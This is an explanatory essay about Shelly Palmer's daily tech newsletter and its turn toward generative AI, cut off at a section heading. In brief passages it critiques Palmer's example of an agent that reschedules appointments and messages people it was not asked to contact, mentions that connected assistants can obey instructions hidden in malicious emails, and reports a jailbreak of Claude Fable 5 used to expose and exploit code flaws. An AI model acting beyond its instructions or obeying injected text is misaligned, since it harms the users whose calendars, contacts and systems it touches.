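# Shelly Palmer's daily newsletter and its turn to generative AI

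## What the newsletter is, who writes it and whom it reaches

Shelly Palmer is an American media and technology consultant who has sent a daily business email since 1996. The email is free and is now called *Think About This*. Since late 2022 it has turned heavily towards generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or code from a written request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Within about a year, AI had replaced crypto and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) at the top of Palmer's yearly list of his most-read posts.

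Later issues also deal with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, using other software, instead of only answering a question. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes an open-source program that lets an existing AI model run commands and handle files on someone's computer. The reporter forwarded some voice memos to an assistant running on OpenClaw to be transcribed. The assistant downloaded and installed transcription software, transcribed the memos and saved the text in a document on the reporter's desktop. An ordinary chatbot could have explained these steps, but the reporter would have had to carry them out.

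### Palmer's background

Palmer came to technology through music and television. He has a degree in film and television from New York University but started out in music, according to Newhouse School's *Newhouse professor says adaptability is key in communications*, a report of a talk he gave to students. He wrote jingles for Meow Mix cat food, composed for television shows and patented systems for interactive television. His university profile, Newhouse School's *Shelly Palmer*, lists him as a past president of the National Academy of Television Arts & Sciences, one of the bodies behind the Emmy Awards. He headed its New York chapter. He now runs a consulting practice, The Palmer Group, covers technology for the local morning show *Good Day New York*, and comments on CNN and CNBC.

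His academic post is more recent. *Media and Tech Thought Leader Joins Newhouse as Professor of Advanced Media* (Loughlin, 2021) announced that he was joining Syracuse University's communications school, the S.I. Newhouse School, as a professor "in residence". He was to teach in its master's program in new media management, beginning with a remote course called New Media Business. He told the school at the time, "Today, every business is a media business," a view that makes every executive a potential reader of his writing about media.

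Palmer built his work around other technologies before AI. He published *Television Disrupted* in 2006, followed by books on social media and data, and in 2021 a guide to blockchain, the shared-ledger technology underneath cryptocurrencies. *Shelly Palmer*, a sales page from the speaker bureau BigSpeak, still promotes the blockchain book as an Amazon number-one bestseller and also lists a keynote called "The Great AI Transformation".

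### From an office memo to a daily email

In a February 2021 essay, Palmer wrote that the newsletter began in 1993 as a daily intelligence brief for his own company. He modeled it on the log of General Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The brief stayed internal until a client came across a copy in 1995, and Palmer began distributing it by email in 1996. The details about the log and the client rest on his memory a quarter of a century later, but the outline is plausible, since many trade newsletters began as internal documents.

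In the same essay, Palmer called that day's email issue 9,109 and said the newsletter's 25th anniversary was about a month away. Twenty-five years is about 9,131 days, so issue 9,109 would fall about three weeks before the anniversary if he sent one every calendar day, including weekends and Christmas. A weekday newsletter would have reached about 6,500 issues. Palmer may have sent one every day, or he may have counted days since the launch and called them issues. The number is better evidence of how long the newsletter has run than of how many emails he sent.

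In the essay, Palmer surveyed his readers on whether curation, picking out the day's important stories for other people, was still worth anything, and whether a daily email was too frequent. Both worries were reasonable by 2021. In 1996 a busy executive had few ways to get a hand-picked list of technology stories every morning, but 25 years later any phone could supply a similar list without a human editor.

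Whatever the replies to the question about frequency were, Palmer kept the daily schedule. His answer on curation is more mixed. The newsletter still includes links that an automated feed could find, but they come after a short signed piece in which he gives his own opinion of one story, which a feed can't supply.

### What a subscriber gets

On weekdays the email opens with the daily commentary, a short signed note, followed by links to the day's stories. The Saturday issue rounds up the week's AI news, and the Sunday issue has a longer essay that Palmer intends as the start of a discussion. That makes seven issues a week, which is consistent with the rate implied by his 2021 count.

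Palmer writes informally and in the first person, more like a colleague sending a note than a reporter. *You Can Talk to Your Data*, an email from the autumn of 2023, opened with "Greetings from Candlewood Lake" (in Connecticut) and introduced that week's Sunday essay. In it, Palmer disputed the belief that a chatbot such as ChatGPT can answer complex business questions more or less by magic. He argued that the real benefit comes when a company builds a system that lets its staff ask questions of the company's own data. He listed the worries an executive would have (whether the data is secure, whether the AI learns from it, whether somebody will sue) and said that all of them had answers, depending on how much risk the company would accept. He ended by asking readers to reply to the email, and signed off with "-s".

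*A distinction with a difference*, an email from just after Thanksgiving, has almost the same structure. Palmer sent greetings from New York and said he had written his Sunday essay to settle a holiday-weekend debate over whether AI can ever be as creative as humans. He thought this was the wrong question for anyone who has to make practical decisions about content. He argued that if the audience can't tell AI-generated work from human work, or doesn't care, "for all practical purposes, there is no difference". He again invited replies and signed with an "-s".

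Palmer's argument about creativity shows that he imagines a reader who has a budget and must decide how to spend it. A painter or a philosopher might care a great deal about where a work came from, even if no viewer could tell. Palmer is not writing for them, so he sets that concern aside in a sentence. He says as much in the email, and the reader can take his claim as advice to a marketing department without accepting it as a theory of art.

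Palmer ended his piece on creativity by asking readers for "thoughts and comments". In the email about company data, he sought sales leads by asking to hear from readers who wondered how to connect their "1st-party data" (the data a company collects from its own customers) to a chatbot. Both emails also have a postscript offering guided visits to CES, the big consumer electronics show in Las Vegas each January.

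The newsletter's current title predates its turn to AI. Palmer and Martin (2019) used it for *Think About This with Shelly Palmer & Ross Martin*, a podcast about business, culture and technology that ran for 37 episodes and stopped in 2020.

### How many people it reaches

Palmer claimed on his subscribe page in September 2026 that more than 600,000 professionals read the newsletter. He gave no open rate (the share of delivered emails that recipients open) with that figure, and a mailing list that has been growing since 1996 is likely to include people who changed jobs or stopped reading years ago.

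Far fewer people may open an issue than receive it. If one in five recipients opened a given issue, a list of 600,000 addresses would mean 120,000 readers; if two in five did, it would mean 240,000. These rates are illustrations, not estimates of Palmer's. Even a published rate could overstate readership, because senders usually measure opens with a tiny invisible image that the mail program fetches from a server, and some mail programs fetch it automatically, whether or not anyone reads the message. The 600,000 figure is therefore best read as the size of the mailing list. It may well be accurate as that, but it doesn't show how many people saw a particular piece about AI. The yearly top-ten lists don't show this either, because they rank posts by page views on Palmer's website and leave out anyone who reads the email and never clicks.

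LinkedIn has named Palmer its "Top Voice in Technology", a title that nearly every biography of him repeats, and speaker bureaus ask high fees for him. Both suggest that people in business know who he is, but neither helps establish whether the newsletter has 50,000 daily readers or 500,000.

Some people read Palmer without subscribing. SaskToday, a news site in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, republishes his pieces and introduced him in 2023 as its "newest columnist". The site did little to adapt the emails into columns. It kept the greeting from Candlewood Lake, the sign-off, the CES postscript and even the request to "simply respond to this email". In the two cases above, SaskToday ran the short note that introduces the Sunday essay rather than the essay itself.

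The republication widens Palmer's audience by an unknown amount. Subscribers to a consultant's mailing list expect him to mention his services occasionally, but readers of a regional news site see the same lines under a columnist's name. SaskToday does identify Palmer as the head of a consulting practice in a biography at the foot of each piece, so attentive readers have fair warning.

### The business around the free email

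The newsletter is free. Palmer makes his living from related work, mainly through The Palmer Group, which advises Fortune 500 companies on technology, media and marketing. Its work includes AI services like those he offered in the email about company data. For CES 2024, he was selling executive briefings and floor tours on site, and online briefings for people who stayed home. *Timing is everything*, another piece that SaskToday republished, promoted his AI for Brand Marketers Summit, a three-day event in New York in June. Readers had to request an invitation, and he promised them "a focused and elite gathering".

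Speaking is the only line of business with public prices. The speakers' bureau BigSpeak lists Palmer's keynote fee at $40,001 and up for events in the United States. *Shelly Palmer*, from a second bureau, Eagles Talent, gives a range of $30,001 to $50,000 for in-person appearances. The two ranges overlap between $40,001 and $50,000, which is probably a decent guide to his asking price, though not necessarily to what clients pay after negotiation. At that price, a few bookings a year would cover much of the cost of a free newsletter. In the keynote that BigSpeak suggests, Palmer tells business leaders that AI is more a challenge of leadership than of technology and that their organizations must keep adapting to it.

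He also teaches for free. He created an online course called Generative AI for Execs, and *Shelly Palmer*, a biography from the Business Council of New York State, credits him as co-founder of Metacademy, a free platform with lessons on generative AI, blockchain, the metaverse and Web3 (a proposed version of the internet that runs on blockchains). Besides teaching executives, the free lessons introduce them to his paid consulting.

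Palmer puts a standard author's note under the posts in his free business newsletter, stating that the piece is "not a sponsored post". He is denying the most blatant arrangement, in which a software company pays for favorable coverage. In later posts, the note also covers his use of AI in the writing.

The general statement at the foot of every post covers payment for the post but not Palmer's other income. The Newhouse School says that he has worked with hundreds of "brands, agencies, broadcasters, publishers and tech platforms". If one of those platforms paid The Palmer Group for advice in March and he praised its new AI model in April, the statement would still be true, because the platform didn't pay for the post. But most readers would want to know about the March contract before they accepted the praise. Palmer could tell them by naming the client whenever he writes about one. The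 general statement can't do this, because it is the same whether or not the company is a client. None of this shows that he has ever softened a judgment for a client.

Even a full client list wouldn't show all of Palmer's financial interest in AI, because he earns money when companies decide they need help with it, whichever vendor they pick. In the email about company data, he argued that the value of generative AI lies in connecting it to a firm's own records, then offered to discuss doing that. He gains if readers agree, though he made the offer openly and the argument may be right.

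This interest doesn't push him to praise everything. That same email begins by playing down ChatGPT. A consultant has good reason to say that a product won't do what the customer hopes out of the box, since he is paid to make it do so. Palmer therefore loses little by criticising a particular AI product or the hype around it, and may even gain work. He would lose much more by concluding that most companies can leave AI alone for a few years.

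## How AI displaced crypto in the coverage, 2022 to 2025

As late as 2022, the most popular posts on Palmer's website were mostly about crypto and the metaverse. Sorted by subject, the entries in his last four yearly top-ten lists look like this:

| Year | AI | Crypto, Web3 or the metaverse | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2023 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

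The two AI posts of 2022 are both about image generators, programs that make a picture from a written description. The only 2024 post that isn't mainly about AI is a general outlook, and AI is prominent even there. Crypto went from six places to none in a single year. It didn't return in 2024 or 2025, although the price of bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, reached new records in both years.

All ten stories in *The Top 10 Stories of 2023* were about AI. Palmer (2023) told his subscribers, "Obviously, 2023 was the year of Generative AI", and added that some of the topics might surprise them. The surprise could only be which AI stories had done well.

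### What the page views can show

A top-ten list depends on both what visitors want to read and what Palmer publishes. If a post's subject made no difference to its page views, and half of his posts in 2023 had been about AI, the chance of AI taking all ten places would have been about one in a thousand (one half to the tenth power). If nine posts in ten had been about AI, the chance would have been about 35%. These estimates are rough because a big news story can raise page views for several posts at once. Still, the 2023 list means either that visitors strongly preferred AI or that Palmer was writing about little else. Finding out which would require a count of all the posts in his dated archive.

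The lists also underrepresent events from late in the year, because posts about them have less time to collect views. No post about ChatGPT made the 2022 list, but ChatGPT came out on November 30, so such a post would have had a month at most. Its absence is very weak evidence of how interested readers were that December.

The top entry of 2022 is about a crypto wallet (the software that holds the keys to someone's cryptocurrency) that was hacked in December 2021. People whose own wallets have been emptied search online for help, and they can find a post like this long after the email went out. Some of crypto's strong showing in 2022 may therefore be left over from the 2021 boom.

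Crypto posts would probably have lost ground in 2023 even without ChatGPT. Bitcoin lost more than 60% of its value during 2022, and FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on November 11, less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared. But the crypto downturn wouldn't explain why AI took every place those posts left, along with the two that had gone to other subjects.

Readers started turning to AI with the arrival of image generators, and ChatGPT sped up that change. OpenAI introduced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and the free Stable Diffusion followed in August. Two of the ten most-viewed posts that year were about image generators, even though they had only part of the year to gather views.

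### Eight days after ChatGPT

Palmer gave his own account of the moment on December 8, 2022, as the guest on a special episode of *The Marketing Companion*, a podcast by the marketing consultant Mark Schaefer. Schaefer advertised the episode with a warning that ChatGPT would end many people's careers as they had known them. He printed an edited transcript in *Why ChatGPT will profoundly transform every marketing career, starting now*.

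Palmer said he was getting hundreds of texts and emails about ChatGPT every day, but it was his own test that had shaken him. He had asked ChatGPT for 200 words "in the style of Shelly Palmer" on a current story. Facebook was warning that it might ban news in the United States if Congress made it pay publishers. ChatGPT returned three paragraphs (about 145 words, as Schaefer printed them), and the second named the bill, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which Palmer hadn't mentioned. He concluded that the AI had done the research he would have done himself. He also recognized the writing as something he would have written, "and Mark at that moment, I got scared".

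He was right to be impressed, but ChatGPT hadn't done any research. It couldn't search the web at the time, and its training data ended in September 2021. Members of Congress had introduced versions of the bill before then, so ChatGPT could match Palmer's description to a name in that data. Its only source for Facebook's new warning was his request, yet the third paragraph sets out what "Facebook argues" against the bill. A human researcher would have looked up what the company had said that week, but ChatGPT must have pieced the arguments together from older material or produced something plausible.

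The evidence on style is also weaker than Palmer's reaction suggests. He told Schaefer that he had written over 19,000 blog posts and guessed that ChatGPT had read some of them. That is nearly two posts a day since the newsletter launched, so he was probably counting very short items. But the three paragraphs don't sound much like him. They have no first person and no joke, and they close on the "growing tensions" between the tech industry and the news media, which almost any business reporter could have written. Palmer knows his own prose better than anyone, but he also knew where this text had come from. A better test would have been to mix it with his real posts and ask regular readers to pick it out.

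ChatGPT reproduced the part of a daily commentary that tells readers what happened, but not the part where Palmer tells them what he thinks. Summarizing events is still a large share of the work, and may be what he meant when he said in a livestream that week, as Schaefer quoted him, "I have been 80% replaced."

On the podcast he was less sure about the word "replaced". He called ChatGPT a time saver and compared it to Wikipedia: "When it's right, it's right. And when it's wrong, it's really wrong." He said he had told people for years that AI does for the mind what the steam shovel did for muscle, and that it no more replaces a person than a jackhammer replaces the worker holding it. "But this is changed now," he added, and described his test. By the end of the interview he was again calling AI "just tools that are making work more efficient".

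Palmer concluded that ChatGPT would greatly help the people who embraced it, and that many of those who didn't would end up in lower-paying jobs. He drew on his experience in the music business. Before 1982, he said, recording music for a commercial or a television show meant hiring a band, singers and perhaps an orchestra. By 1986 he could play all the instrumental parts himself at one digital workstation. The number of musicians he and his colleagues used fell in one year from 600, with perhaps 90 singers, to about 300.

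I don't think his own example supports that.

Composers with workstations gained because they no longer had to pay a band. Embracing the new equipment helped a violinist only if she could become a composer too, and the industry didn't need 300 more composers. Palmer's figures come from memory, but if they are roughly right, attitude mattered less than which job a person had when the technology arrived. Palmer had benefited from the change, which may be why he remembered it as encouraging.

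Palmer had only just begun to use the technology in this form, and his inexperience showed in how he explained it. He told Schaefer that reinforcement learning is the main way to train such models, and compared it to a toddler learning by trial and error what a rattle does. Models like the one behind ChatGPT instead get most of their ability by learning to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. OpenAI used reinforcement learning afterwards, with people's ratings of the answers, to make the model more helpful.

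Schaefer reported getting an answer from ChatGPT that it was learning from every interaction. Palmer said only that the point needed to be "slightly honed". The answer was wrong, and neither man caught the error. The model doesn't change during a conversation, although OpenAI can use people's feedback when it trains a later version.

### The "C/G Boundary" and the Generative Era

A year after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, Palmer (2023), in *Humanity has reached 1 GE*, named that date the "Curation/Generation AI Boundary", or C/G Boundary. He wrote that people had used AI mainly to curate and organize existing material before then, and that afterward AI could generate content and solutions by itself. He called the period after the boundary the "Generative Era", or GE, and counted its years like birthdays, so the first anniversary was 1 GE and November 30, 2026 would be 4 GE.

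November 30, 2022 is too late a date for the start of generative AI. OpenAI had opened GPT-3, an earlier text generator, to a limited audience in June 2020, according to Porchlight Books' *The Nine*, a bookseller's page on a business book. Almost Timely News' *ChatGPT Turns 1. What Have We Learned?* (2023), an anniversary issue of another newsletter, dates GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, to March 2022. The image generators in Palmer's top-ten list also came before the November date.

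Palmer told Schaefer on a podcast that he had wanted the astronomer Carl Sagan to deliver a passage that Sagan had written but never spoken. A friend with a voice-cloning model produced the audio, and Palmer played it over a montage of photographs in a ten-minute keynote for CES. He said this had been "a year ago", but the web address he gave was for CES 2021, which took place almost two years before the podcast.

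The date works much better as a marker of when the public gained access to the technology. Schaefer noted that a million people signed up for ChatGPT in five days, whereas earlier systems had mostly stayed with developers. The number of large language models also grew, from a handful in March 2022 to tens of thousands a year and a half later, according to Almost Timely News. One of that handful, Google's BERT, was built to analyze text rather than write it, and Google used it to improve search results. This fits Palmer's description of the earlier period, in which he said AI was used "predominantly", not exclusively, for curation.

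Palmer's second date, September 2021, is harder to defend. He wrote that it also matters because human work has since become more difficult to tell from work that AI had a part in. He chose that month because it was the original "knowledge cutoff" of OpenAI's model, the point where its training data ended. But the cutoff has no bearing on when people began publishing the model's output, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT to the public until 14 months later.

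The email's boldest claim is that at 1 GE "no content can be guaranteed to be original". By "original", Palmer seems to mean made by a human without AI. He is largely right if readers have only the text to go on. Schaefer had provided an example within days of ChatGPT's release. His article introducing the podcast includes two bland paragraphs about OpenAI and the future of content, followed by the line "By the way, the last two paragraphs were created by ChatGPT." Without that line, readers could not have been sure whether a person had written them.

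But people rarely have only the text to go on. A teacher who watches a student write an essay by hand in an exam room knows who wrote it, and a novelist can produce notebooks and drafts, which are tedious to fake well. The text alone never guaranteed much before 2022 either, since executives have long hired ghostwriters and students have long copied. ChatGPT made it easier to pass off words as your own, which used to require a person to write them or a source to copy from and now takes a free account and a few seconds. Palmer's sentence would be less striking but true if it said that no content can be guaranteed by reading it.

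The boundary is most useful as a test for old material. If a text can be shown to have existed in 2015, ChatGPT didn't write it. By that test, humans wrote most of Palmer's archive, which goes back to the 1990s.

The biographies on Palmer's site don't show when he began to market himself as an AI expert, because the site puts his current biography under old posts as well as new ones. A page from 2010, for example, advertises an AI course. The copy of the 1 GE email on SaskToday is better evidence, since a news site has little reason to revise a columnist's biography. The biography there already lists Generative AI for Execs, so Palmer was probably offering the course within a year of ChatGPT's release.

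## What the issues say about models, vendors and work

At the end of March 2025, Palmer sent out *OpenAI's big week*, a Saturday roundup with six items, five of them about AI. Each item has a headline and at most a few lines introducing a longer piece. In most of them, he takes technology news and draws a point that a manager could use.

The first item promotes Palmer's own guide to writing an AI agent. He tells readers that this takes "a mindset shift", though many would assume it takes a programmer, and that they should think of an agent as "a new way to delegate". Managers delegate all the time, so the comparison makes an unfamiliar technology look like something they are already good at.

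Another item is about the image generator that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT that week. So many people used it that OpenAI had to limit how many pictures they could make. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, joked that the company's GPUs (the chips that run AI models) were melting. A marketing department that hoped to produce its artwork this way could learn that a supplier may suddenly ration a popular service. The item is headlined "The Real Cost of AI Image Generation", but Palmer gives no cost.

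He also links to a television segment in which he explains AI shopping. He writes that ChatGPT, Claude (Anthropic's chatbot) and LLaMA are becoming "the go-to platforms" for researching products and even deciding what to buy, but he doesn't say how many shoppers use them this way. LLaMA is an odd inclusion because it is a family of models that Meta publishes for developers to build on, and few shoppers would know they were using it.

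The one item without AI concerns a journalist whom US officials had accidentally added to a Signal group chat about military strikes. Palmer is forgiving about the mistake but says security rules exist "to prevent human error from becoming a systemic failure". His title, "Passwords on Post-It Notes", suits the story because the officials had moved a sensitive conversation to a consumer messaging app, much as an employee sticks a password to a monitor to avoid an inconvenient procedure.

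The remaining two items cover Google's Gemini 2.5 models and a technical standard called MCP. Palmer says in both that the news broke "yesterday", but Google made its announcement on Tuesday and OpenAI made its own on Wednesday, and this issue came out on Saturday. He evidently pasted in the openings of his weekday posts without changing them. The mistake is harmless, and reusing posts helps explain how one person can fill seven issues a week.

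### A new model in two sentences

Palmer's item on Gemini 2.5 is typical of how he covers model releases in the roundup. He reports that the new models pause to "think" before they answer, and that this puts Google in "feature parity" with OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and xAI.

A reasoning model spends the extra time writing, so "pause" is a misleading word. It first generates text that works through the problem step by step, then draws on that text to write an answer. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Google trained the model to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Google hides the intermediate text from users.

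Palmer uses "feature parity" to mean only that Google now sells this kind of model too, which doesn't tell a buyer whose model is better. Google claimed more in its announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, where Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, wrote that the first model in the family led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The model had also entered the LMArena ranking in first place. LMArena asks people which of two anonymous answers to the same question they prefer, so a pleasant answer with a mistake in it can beat a dull one that is correct.

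Palmer was more cautious than Google, since he repeated none of these scores in the roundup. But a manager choosing between models also needs to know what the vendor hasn't shown. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Google didn't disclose the model's architecture, size, training methods or training data. The training data might especially concern a company lawyer, because copyright owners have sued AI companies over it. Palmer had no safety results to pass on that week because Google didn't publish a model card (a summary of a model's tests and known risks) until mid-April, but he could have told readers that the card was missing.

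He couldn't have given the price, because Google didn't set it until the following week. DeepLearning.AI lists it as $1.25 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, for requests of up to 200,000 tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so summarizing a 75,000-word report in 1,500 words would cost 12.5 cents for the input and 2 cents for the summary. Google also charges the output rate for the model's hidden reasoning, so 8,000 tokens of it would add 8 cents. For a business, the main practical difference between a model that "thinks" and one that doesn't is that the first costs more and takes longer, though its answers may be better.

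### Rivals, standards and a government order

Palmer was more excited about MCP, a standard Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to other software and data. In *The MCP revolution*, a daily commentary from the same week as the roundup, he reported that OpenAI would support MCP across its products even though Anthropic is a direct rival. He wrote that this was "much bigger" than it sounded.

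An example shows why he thought so. A company might use five AI products and want each to work with 20 internal systems, such as its calendar and sales records. It could need 100 separate connectors, one for every pair, if there were no common standard. A standard reduces this to 25 pieces of work, because each system needs one connector and each AI product needs to support the standard once. The company can also replace an AI product without rebuilding the connectors. Palmer's judgment held up well, since Google said within two weeks that it would support MCP too.

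In the version that SaskToday ran, Palmer twice calls MCP the "Management Control Protocol". It stands for Model Context Protocol and, as the name suggests, supplies a model with context from other programs. Palmer's name for it sounds like a system for supervising AI, and an executive could easily have thought that OpenAI had agreed to some new form of oversight. MCP can actually add to the need for oversight, because an assistant connected to a mailbox may mistake instructions in a malicious email for instructions from its user. Palmer didn't raise this risk in the note.

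Browsers became another area of competition in 2025. An AI browser can act on the page its user is looking at, such as by filling in a form or comparing prices across several tabs. *ChatGPT's limitations, Opera Neon and more*, a Saturday roundup from late May, featured Neon, a browser from the Norwegian company Opera, and a line on SaskToday described it as "the first AI agentic browser". The phrase was Opera's own, and at most Opera was the first to announce such a browser. Neon didn't reach its first users until the autumn, after Perplexity, a company known for its AI search service, had released a browser called Comet. OpenAI followed with Atlas in October, while Google was adding Gemini to Chrome. A release date would have been more useful than Opera's slogan to readers who wanted to try an AI browser.

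In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline days after its launch, which customers could not have foreseen by comparing vendors' features. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported for Fortune that access had returned worldwide and called the result "a fragile truce". The law firm Steptoe explained in a column that the order was based on a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Someone had used it to make Fable point out security flaws in code and, in one case, show how to exploit one.

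As conditions of Fable's return, Anthropic promised to search for weaknesses in its own security, tell the government about malicious use and coordinate later launches with officials, according to Steptoe. The Commerce Department's AI lab also tested the model's new safety filter. Palmer left these conditions out of his post on the return, although they would have been useful to his readers. Coordinating launches with the government could make Anthropic's next model arrive later than a customer had planned for. The conditions are also some of the best evidence of how likely another interruption was, which a company that depended on Fable would want to know.

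Such a company could have used the same connectors with another vendor's model while Fable was unavailable if it had connected its systems through MCP, the standard Palmer had promoted a year earlier. It would still have had to check that the substitute did the work properly.

### Teaching managers to use agents

Before Palmer's guide to agents led the March roundup, he had given it its own daily commentary, *What is AI agent and how to write one?*, in which he promised to explain what agents are, how they work and how to build one "using tools you already know". He sent readers to it again in *How to write your first AI Agent (updated)*, where he kept most of the wording and added "It's easy." On Memorial Day he offered it as "a super fun step into the world of AI agents" in *How to write your first AI agent*, and five days later it led the Saturday issue that featured Opera's browser.

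Palmer promoted one post, a beginner's guide, in at least five emails over about two months. This was reasonable, because a beginner's guide doesn't go out of date in a week and many subscribers would have missed it the first time. But each email also sends more people to the page, so if a post he promotes five times gets more views than one he promotes once, the difference may be weak evidence of which subject his readers prefer. Anyone using his yearly top-ten lists to measure interest in agents would need to allow for the repeated promotion.

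Palmer's idea of delegation is a good starting point, provided the manager remembers to say what result is wanted, give the agent access to the right files, set limits on what it may do alone and check its work. An agent may not work out unstated limits the way an experienced human assistant often does.

Palmer's example shows the problem, apparently without his noticing. In *Is the future agents or apps?*, he imagines a reader stuck in traffic who has forgotten to reserve a table for dinner. The reader asks an agent to get a 7:30 table for two at the best-rated Italian restaurant in midtown and to text Sarah the details. The agent books the highest-rated restaurant with a table free, "moves your calendar conflicts and sends messages to all interested parties". Palmer adds that "this exists today".

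Settling for the best *available* restaurant is a sensible reading of the reader's request, but the reader hadn't asked the agent to move appointments. If the conflict at 7:30 was a call with an important client, the reader might have preferred to eat later. The reader had also asked the agent to text one person, but it wrote to everyone it identified as involved. Palmer presents all this as convenience, but a careful manager would want the agent to ask before it changed anything that affected other people.

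He uses the example to ask "who wins and who loses?" and leaves the answer to his Sunday essay. The example suggests some losers. Someone looking for a restaurant in an app scrolls past several names and may pick the third because the menu looks good. An agent that follows the instruction literally will always book the top-rated place with a free table, so a restaurant rated 4.6 could lose nearly all of this business to a neighbor rated 4.7. The booking app may still process the reservation, but nobody sees the other restaurants it might have promoted.

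Palmer also warned readers about agents. In another email he joked that they should expect an endless wave of agents "confidently misunderstanding your requests, overpromising results" and insisting they were ["just here to help"]. In December 2025 he published a post on the subject, "Beware of Agents: A Cautionary Tale". These warnings are hard to reconcile with "It's easy." Setting up a simple agent may well be easy, but deciding what to let it do without permission is harder, and a beginner needs help with that before giving it access to a calendar or mailbox.

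### Is search traffic down by 30 to 45 percent?

Much of Palmer's advice to marketers rests on the idea that people are moving from search engines, which return links, to answer engines, which return a written reply. Many answer engines use retrieval-augmented generation. When someone asks which running shoes suit flat feet, the system searches for relevant pages, adds useful passages from them to the question, and has a language model write an answer based on those passages. A company can use the same process with its own documents, which is one way to build the kind of system Palmer recommended in his 2023 email about company data.

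Retrieval gives the model newer and more specific information than it learned in training, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The search may turn up an outdated page, or the model may misread a good one. Retrieval can also reduce visits to the pages it draws on. A shoe shop may supply the best advice on flat feet and still get no visit, because the customer has already read the answer.

Palmer told readers that search traffic was down 30 to 45%, depending on the industry. Other estimates come close to the bottom of that range. Kaushik (2025), in *AI Age Marketing*, forecast from his own calculations that companies would lose 30% of their organic traffic (visits from unpaid search results) and 15% of their traffic from paid advertising going into 2026. Coven's *The AEO Revolution*, a web page aimed at small businesses, gives a measured figure from the marketing software company HubSpot,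 whose customers' organic traffic had fallen 27% in a year.

If every industry had lost between 30% and 45%, the average loss couldn't be as low as 27%. HubSpot's customers aren't a cross-section of all businesses, and the two figures may cover different periods, so this doesn't prove Palmer wrong. But it suggests that 30% is closer to a typical loss than to the smallest one, and neither estimate supports 45%.

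The people who publish these figures may be right, but they also tend to sell a remedy and would not gain from finding that the problem was small. By Coven's account, HubSpot launched a $50-a-month tool for "answer engine optimization" (making a company more visible in AI answers) in the same week that it disclosed the 27% drop. Kaushik followed his forecast with tactics for recovering about half of the lost traffic. Palmer advises companies on marketing.

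"Search traffic" can also mean either the number of searches people make or the number of visits websites get from them. In *AI Search*, Solis noted that Apple had seen Google searches fall in its Safari browser and that Google had reportedly denied a decline. Websites can lose visitors even if Google is right. Suppose 1,000 searches used to bring a group of websites 400 visits. If the number of searches rises to 1,100 but only 26% of them now lead to a visit, the websites get 286 visits, a drop of nearly 29%. Solis attributes some of the lost traffic to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the links. On this account, people still search but click less often because the summaries have already answered their questions.

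The growth of AI referrals doesn't make up for much of this yet. Coven reports that visits from ChatGPT and similar services to HubSpot's customers had tripled. A site that used to get 60 of every 100 visits from search and one from a chatbot would lose 16 visits if search traffic fell 27%, and gain two if chatbot traffic tripled. Most companies already record where their visitors come from, so a manager can compare this year's figures with last year's in a few minutes instead of relying on an average.

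### Will code and content be almost free?

Palmer wrote in 2025 that code and content would be "essentially free" in 36 months, which puts the deadline in 2028. He made this forecast, his boldest, after writing about a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "English is the new programming language." The next day he told readers, "This is not a prediction; it is a heads-up." He expected the change to disrupt marketing, software development, content production and legal services, which all rely on the scarcity of technical skills.

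It is a prediction. It has a date and an outcome, and calling it a heads-up only makes it sound more certain.

Whether the prediction comes true depends on what Palmer means by code and content. If he means a first draft, it had nearly come true when he wrote it. At the Gemini 2.5 price of $10 per million output tokens, a 1,000-word article cost a little over one cent to generate. Ten thousand lines of code, at roughly ten tokens a line, cost about a dollar. Hidden reasoning and failed attempts would multiply those costs, but the total would still be tiny compared with a writer's or programmer's pay.

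A finished product costs more than its draft. Somebody has to decide what the software should do, check that it does it, and repair it when it fails. A client pays a lawyer to write a contract, but also to know which clauses matter in this deal and to be accountable for mistakes. AI is taking over parts of this work too, especially testing and repair, so these costs may fall a long way by 2028. But they won't necessarily fall as fast as the price of generating text, and Palmer gave no reason in the email to think they would.

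The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly takes a different view of how AI-written code will affect programmers. He argues that earlier tools made old skills obsolete but still left the world with more programmers, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He thinks AI will reinvent programming, and that people will still need to understand how it works to use the tools well. Like Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, O'Reilly has an interest in the outcome, since his company sells books and courses to programmers.

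Both forecasts could be right. Palmer's is about the price of code and O'Reilly's is about the number of people who work on it, and customers often buy much more of something when it gets cheap. A small business that could never afford custom software might order some if the price fell by 90%. But earlier tools still needed a person to write the program, while an AI agent can both write and test it, so O'Reilly's history is a weaker guide than it looks. Palmer's story about digital workstations, which halved his demand for musicians, is a precedent for less work.

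## What the newsletter criticises in AI, and how it uses AI itself

Palmer expects AI to make content almost free, and most of the time he helps his readers prepare for that. In July 2024, though, one use of AI made him furious. During the Paris Olympics, Google ran "Dear Sydney", a television commercial for its chatbot, Gemini. In it, a father explains that his young daughter, a runner, wants to write to her idol, the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. According to MediaPost's *Google's 'Dear Sydney' Gets the Apple 'Crush!' Treatment*, he considers himself "pretty good with words" but thinks this letter has to be "just right", so he asks Gemini to help his daughter tell McLaughlin-Levrone how inspiring she is and to mention that the girl plans to break the hurdler's world record one day. He also passes on the girl's own joke, "sorry, not sorry".

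Palmer titled his essay "Why Google's 'Dear Sydney' Ad Makes Me Want to Scream".

### The case against the letter

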